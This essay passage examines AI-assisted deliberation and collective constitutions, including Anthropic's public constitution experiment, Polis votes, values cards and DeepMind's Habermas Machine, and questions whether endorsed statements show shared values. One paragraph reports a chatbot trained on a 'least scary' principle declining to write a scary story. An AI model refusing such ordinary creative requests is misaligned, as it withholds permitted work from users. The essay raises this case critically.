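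Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) have the same modest aim. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, they propose a process for finding "common-ground policies" that they think could serve AI laboratories and speed up peace deals. The parties to a peace deal seldom share many values, but they can still welcome an end to the fighting.

This reply is convincing when voters can tell what a rule will make the chatbot do. For example, everyone who voted for the chatbot to ask clarifying questions knew roughly what to expect. The reply is much less convincing for a vague rule, because people who approve of the wording may dislike the behaviour it produces.

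One of the principles, for example, is to choose the response that is "least scary". The model trained on the public's constitution declined when researchers asked it for a very scary story about death. A model trained on Anthropic's own constitution began a story about a girl alone at home who hears a noise downstairs. Some of the people who voted for a chatbot that isn't scary may have meant that it shouldn't threaten anyone, and they might be annoyed that it declined to write a scary story.

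The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* also describes the hope that such a constitution "better reflects the public's values". The votes are better evidence that people approve of the rules than that the rules reflect their values. Huang and colleagues warn that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it, and suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases. A vote on two replies to the request for a scary story would have shown what people meant.

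### Two runs for comparison

Klingefjord and colleagues ran Polis twice to compare it with values cards, each time with a representative sample of 300 Americans. In the first run, they repeated Anthropic's request for help choosing rules for a chatbot and reused 25 of its early statements. In the second, they asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl considering an abortion, and started the voting with 25 answers from their own interviews.

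Afterwards, participants in all three studies answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The values-card participants gave more positive answers to every question the researchers considered relevant, including whether their contributions expressed what they cared about and whether they trusted the process.

These questions measured satisfaction, which can be high whether or not people share a value. Walter and Denise could both say that their contributions expressed what they care about, even if they care about different things. The values-card participants had also been interviewed about their own lives, while the Polis participants mostly clicked buttons. People may feel better represented after a personal conversation even if it produces a less accurate record of their values.

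The run about abortion would have allowed a better comparison, because both methods dealt with the same question. The researchers could have taken pairs of people who shared a Polis statement and pairs who shared a card, and asked each person which replies to the girl fitted their text. More agreement within each pair for cards than for statements would be good evidence that cards leave less room for interpretation. Klingefjord and colleagues make a reasonable case that they do, but the survey didn't test it.

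### Other exercises and other countries

Different exercises use the word "consensus" for different levels of agreement. *Recursive Public*, vTaiwan's report on a 2023 project about how to govern AI, found "firm consensus" on 307 of 389 statements (79%), using a threshold of 70% agreement. A statement with 70% approval in each of two groups of 100 would score 0.48 on Polis, far too low to have entered Anthropic's constitution. The project also recruited people through participants' contacts, so its participants may have been more alike than a random sample.

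Meta held a forum on chatbots for more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed concrete proposals in video groups of about ten. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, each country also had a control group, so the organisers could tell which changes of opinion came from the discussion. One question was whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots, which leaves less room for interpretation than "Choose the response that is most friendly".

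The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, analysed a sample of the forum's discussions to learn what participants prioritised and how they thought about chatbots. Researchers could use such discussions to check whether people in different countries who supported the same proposal understood it the same way. Votes alone can't show this. A proposal, like one of Schwartz's portraits, may also be easier to accept in one language than in another.

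Some of these studies are small. Civic AI's *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026) covers a more recent Polis exercise, not run by an AI laboratory, in which 62 people voted on 20 statements about AI over three days in March 2026. For what appears to be the same exercise, Civic AI reports broad consensus across three opinion groups on 14 of the statements. The most popular statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94% approval overall and 88% in the group that approved least. Participants split evenly, 43% to 43%, on whether companies must help workers they replace with AI.

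Reporting approval in the least enthusiastic group is useful because readers can understand it without knowing how many groups there were. But the 62 participants cast only 671 votes, an average of about 34 per statement, or 11 from each group, so one person changing their vote can move a group's approval by nine percentage points.

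## Group statements written by AI: the Habermas Machine

Polis voters can reject a statement, but they can't ask for a better one. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets people do this, called the Habermas Machine. It uses language models to write a statement for a small group, collect the members' objections and revise the text. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

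The Habermas Machine's developers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They summarize his theory as proposing that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Habermas replied that they had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025).

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) suggests that the rounds of criticism push participants to consider underlying reasons, and perhaps help them better understand the values they share. If so, group members who endorse the same final statement might have more in common than people who vote the same way on a Polis statement.

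### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members, who discuss three questions in about an hour. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, members have five minutes to write their opinion in private. The opinions averaged 65 words and usually included a justification.

A language model trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly then drafts 16 candidate statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each member's opinion to predict how they would rank the candidates. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

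The voting rule, the Schulze method, favours compromise. Suppose two members most like a statement in favour of votes at 16, two most like a statement against it, and the fifth most likes a cautious statement about trying it in local elections. The first four all rank the cautious statement second. If only first choices counted, the cautious statement would come last with one vote. The Schulze method compares the candidates in pairs, and the cautious statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins.

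The system repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members themselves rate and rank. The same rule picks a winner from their real rankings, and each member writes a criticism of it. The models use the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, each member chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The members never talk to one another during the process.

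### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write statements for the other five. These mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's in 56% of comparisons, although *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports this figure as a share of participants.

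The margin is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, compared with 105 for the human mediators), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

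The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. Members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, after they had put in more work, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the later statements came from a version of the system that didn't receive them. Members ranked the statements that used their criticisms above those that didn't.

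Members also rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues summarised a group's ratings in one number:

group agreement = difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 percentage points and a four-to-one split scores 60, so one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person making that move in every five discussions. In the first of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

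A comparison sample of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement. Their agreement didn't rise, so reading other people's views wasn't enough to produce the change. These participants also skipped the criticism stage, so the missing statement may not be the only reason. But groups with a human mediator skipped that stage too, and in an exploratory analysis their agreement rose about as much in the rounds where the human's statement won.

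The machine's statements reflected the minority's views as well as the majority's. When members disagreed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Its position had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because people in the minority had more to criticise. Opinion still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of these rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

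The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week for three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Members again endorsed the statements, and their views moved closer together.

Different groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker, and there was no shift on Brexit.

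### Accepting a wording, moving closer and sharing a value

Tessler and colleagues measured whether members accepted the same wording by asking "do you personally agree with this statement?" They measured whether members' positions on the question moved closer by comparing ratings before and after. They didn't measure whether members held the same value, which is different from both.

One survey question came fairly close to a recognition test. After 66.6% of rounds, members said that the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. That figure is strikingly high, given that the statement was written for five people.

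But after 60.3% of rounds, members also reported that their view hadn't changed. The two answers must overlap in at least 27% of rounds (66.6 + 60.3 − 100), so members quite often preferred the group's words for a view they already held. Some may just have thought the statement was better written.

A decoy would have helped here too. Every group in the assembly discussed the same questions, so the researchers could have shown members some of the dozens of statements written for other groups. If members had preferred those to their own words just as often, the 66.6% would show mainly that the system writes well.

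### Two reasons for fewer prisoners

Suppose Helen and Graham are in a group discussing whether Britain should send fewer people to prison. Helen agrees, because she thinks prison is too harsh for petty thieves, who lose their jobs and homes, and she wants them to get help. Graham thinks prison is too soft, since a thief can lie on a bunk watching television at the taxpayer's expense. But he somewhat disagrees with sending fewer people there, because he assumes the alternative is to let them off.

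The winning statement begins "We believe that too many people are in prison for minor offences" and recommends community sentences instead. Helen writes that these sentences should help people change. Graham, who hadn't considered community sentences, likes the idea of thieves scrubbing walls in public, but writes that the work must be hard. The revised statement recommends "demanding and constructive" community sentences. Helen and Graham both prefer it to the first version and strongly agree with it.

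The researchers would correctly record that two people with opposing positions had endorsed one statement, that its revision had addressed both their criticisms, and that Graham had moved to Helen's side. But Graham changed his position because he learned about another form of punishment. He still wants offenders to suffer for what they did, and Helen still wants them to suffer less.

Their agreement would end as soon as a court had to choose a sentence. Helen would send a shoplifter who is addicted to heroin to a treatment programme, and Graham would make him sweep the streets. Each could defend their choice as demanding and constructive.

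### Approval as the target

The system could easily produce a statement like this, because it selects for approval at every stage. The first model learned from statements people had rated highly, the second predicts what members will like, and the voting rule picks the candidate with the broadest support. A draft that explained why prison is wrong for minor offences would lose either Helen's vote or Graham's. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to get people to agree and then treated agreement as evidence that deliberation had worked.

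The designers had reason to check whether their system met its goal, and comparing it with human mediators was a fair way to do that. The objection is stronger if someone treats the high approval as evidence of shared values.

Votes on Polis also reward vague statements, but outside raters judged the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence that it didn't win by being vague. The follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that statements for much larger groups might become short and bland. It proposes finding common ground first in groups of ten, then between clusters of those groups, which would let people inspect the statements at each level. But if each level again selects for approval, a reason that survives in Helen's group could easily disappear at the next level.

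A detailed statement can also leave out why people support it. The researchers' analysis of minority views couldn't detect this either, because it converted each text into an embedding and measured only where the text fell on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. That line doesn't distinguish reasons such as "too harsh" and "too soft", so once Graham supports fewer prison sentences, he falls close to Helen on it, even though nobody else in the group may share his reason.

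Participants usually gave reasons in their opinions, and the researchers have released their data. Independent coders could compare the justifications written before the discussion by pairs of members who later strongly endorsed the same statement. This would be cheap and would show how common pairs like Helen and Graham are, but not whether the discussion had changed anyone's reasons, because members didn't write a second opinion at the end.

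We also know little about how long the changes last, because members rated their positions again immediately after the session. The assembly met three times, so it would have been easy to repeat the first week's questions in the third. By contrast, the Swedish researchers who secretly reversed people's political answers asked again after a week.

### How the researchers understand common ground

The researchers don't claim that everyone who endorses a statement has the same values. In their original paper, they suggest that some members may endorse it as the result of a fair process even if it doesn't fully match their view, a kind of "settled disagreement". In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as whatever participants accept for the purposes of conversation "without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs".

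By that definition, Helen and Graham have found common ground, and their different reasons don't matter. This is a sensible aim for a committee that has to agree on a text. But the survey asked members whether they *personally* agreed, so a high rating should indicate more than a fair process. The follow-up also describes the machine's statements as expressing shared values, in the form "We believe ABC". A reader who sees only the final text can't tell that "we" includes people whose reasons differ as Helen's and Graham's do.

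The researchers can better answer the worry about politeness, because members wrote and voted in private and so had less reason to please one another than people talking face to face. In surveys, members almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

Privacy also has a drawback. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system takes people's preferences as given and tries to satisfy as many as possible, while deliberation should let people challenge one another's reasons and reconsider what they want. He is right that members can't question one another. If Graham had told Helen that prison was too comfortable, she would have found out in a minute that they disagreed. But he goes too far when he claims that the process leaves no room for disagreement, since a group statement can describe where members differ.

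### Later studies

In a more recent American experiment, people could question one another directly. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 people to 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

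The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, as scored by a language model on qualities such as justification and respect. But positions moved closer in all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, the gap between a group's two most distant members shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.37 in the video groups. So people who discussed a policy without AI help also converged, while the British participants who only read one another's opinions didn't. Being able to answer each other may explain the difference, though the studies also differed in country, topics and measures.

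Li and colleagues improved on this by asking about reasons. People who had talked to the chatbot reported a slightly better understanding of why opponents held their views, but this advantage was no longer significant after the discussion. People can also overestimate how well they understand an opponent. And Helen could understand Graham's reasons perfectly without agreeing with them.

In an earlier experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each online political argument an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak in public, but neither side's policy positions changed.

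Who takes part could also affect the results. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the participants may have more similar values than the public even before they deliberate.

*Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, to reduce the time and attention participants spend on reading and writing. Agreement between representatives would be even weaker evidence of a shared value, since Helen and Graham might never have read the statement their representatives accepted.

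### Applying the statement to new cases

Researchers could test whether members agree on more than the wording of their statement by asking them to apply it to cases they haven't discussed. After the final vote, each member would judge 20 new cases alone. For the prison group, one case might be the shoplifter with a heroin addiction, for whom members would choose either treatment or unpaid work. Another might be a teenager who sprayed graffiti on a station, for whom they would choose either cleaning it off in front of commuters or attending an art course.

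The researchers should write the cases after reading the group's opinions and criticisms, so that they can choose cases where the members' reasons lead to different verdicts. Easy cases would prove little. Helen and Graham, for example, would both keep a first-time litterer out of prison. As with the electric fence cases, each description should include the relevant facts, such as how often people reoffend after each type of sentence.

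Members would say what the statement recommends in each case and what they think should happen. If they agreed on what it recommends but not on what should happen, they would understand the text in the same way without sharing the value behind it. If they disagreed on what it recommends, the statement would be too vague to settle the cases.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) offers a way to score the answers. In its experiments, groups of three discuss how to divide a budget between three charities. Each member proposes a division alone before and after the discussion, and the researchers measure how closely the proposals agree with Krippendorff's alpha. Comparing these proposals is closer to the test needed here than a vote on a shared text. But members divide the money between the same charities they discussed, so they may only be repeating a compromise. They would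 have to divide a budget between new charities to show whether they had come to care about the same things.

The prison test would also need a comparison, since two Britons might agree about many sentences without having discussed anything. Suppose pairs from different groups, matched for their original positions, typically give the same verdict on 11 of the 20 cases. If about half of all verdicts favour each option, alpha is about 0.12. If pairs who endorsed the same statement also agree on 11, their endorsement doesn't help us predict how they would judge a new case. If they agree on 17, alpha is about 0.71, and the discussion has probably given them something in common beyond the text. Repeating the test a month later with fresh cases would show whether the effect lasted.

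People can still reach the same verdict for different reasons, as Ruth and Tom did when they each owned up to a mistake. So the researchers could ask members to explain a few verdicts and use the explanations to write harder cases. For example, Helen and Graham might both choose treatment for the shoplifter, but Graham because he thinks withdrawal is a worse punishment than sweeping streets. The next case should then offer a treatment that doesn't hurt.
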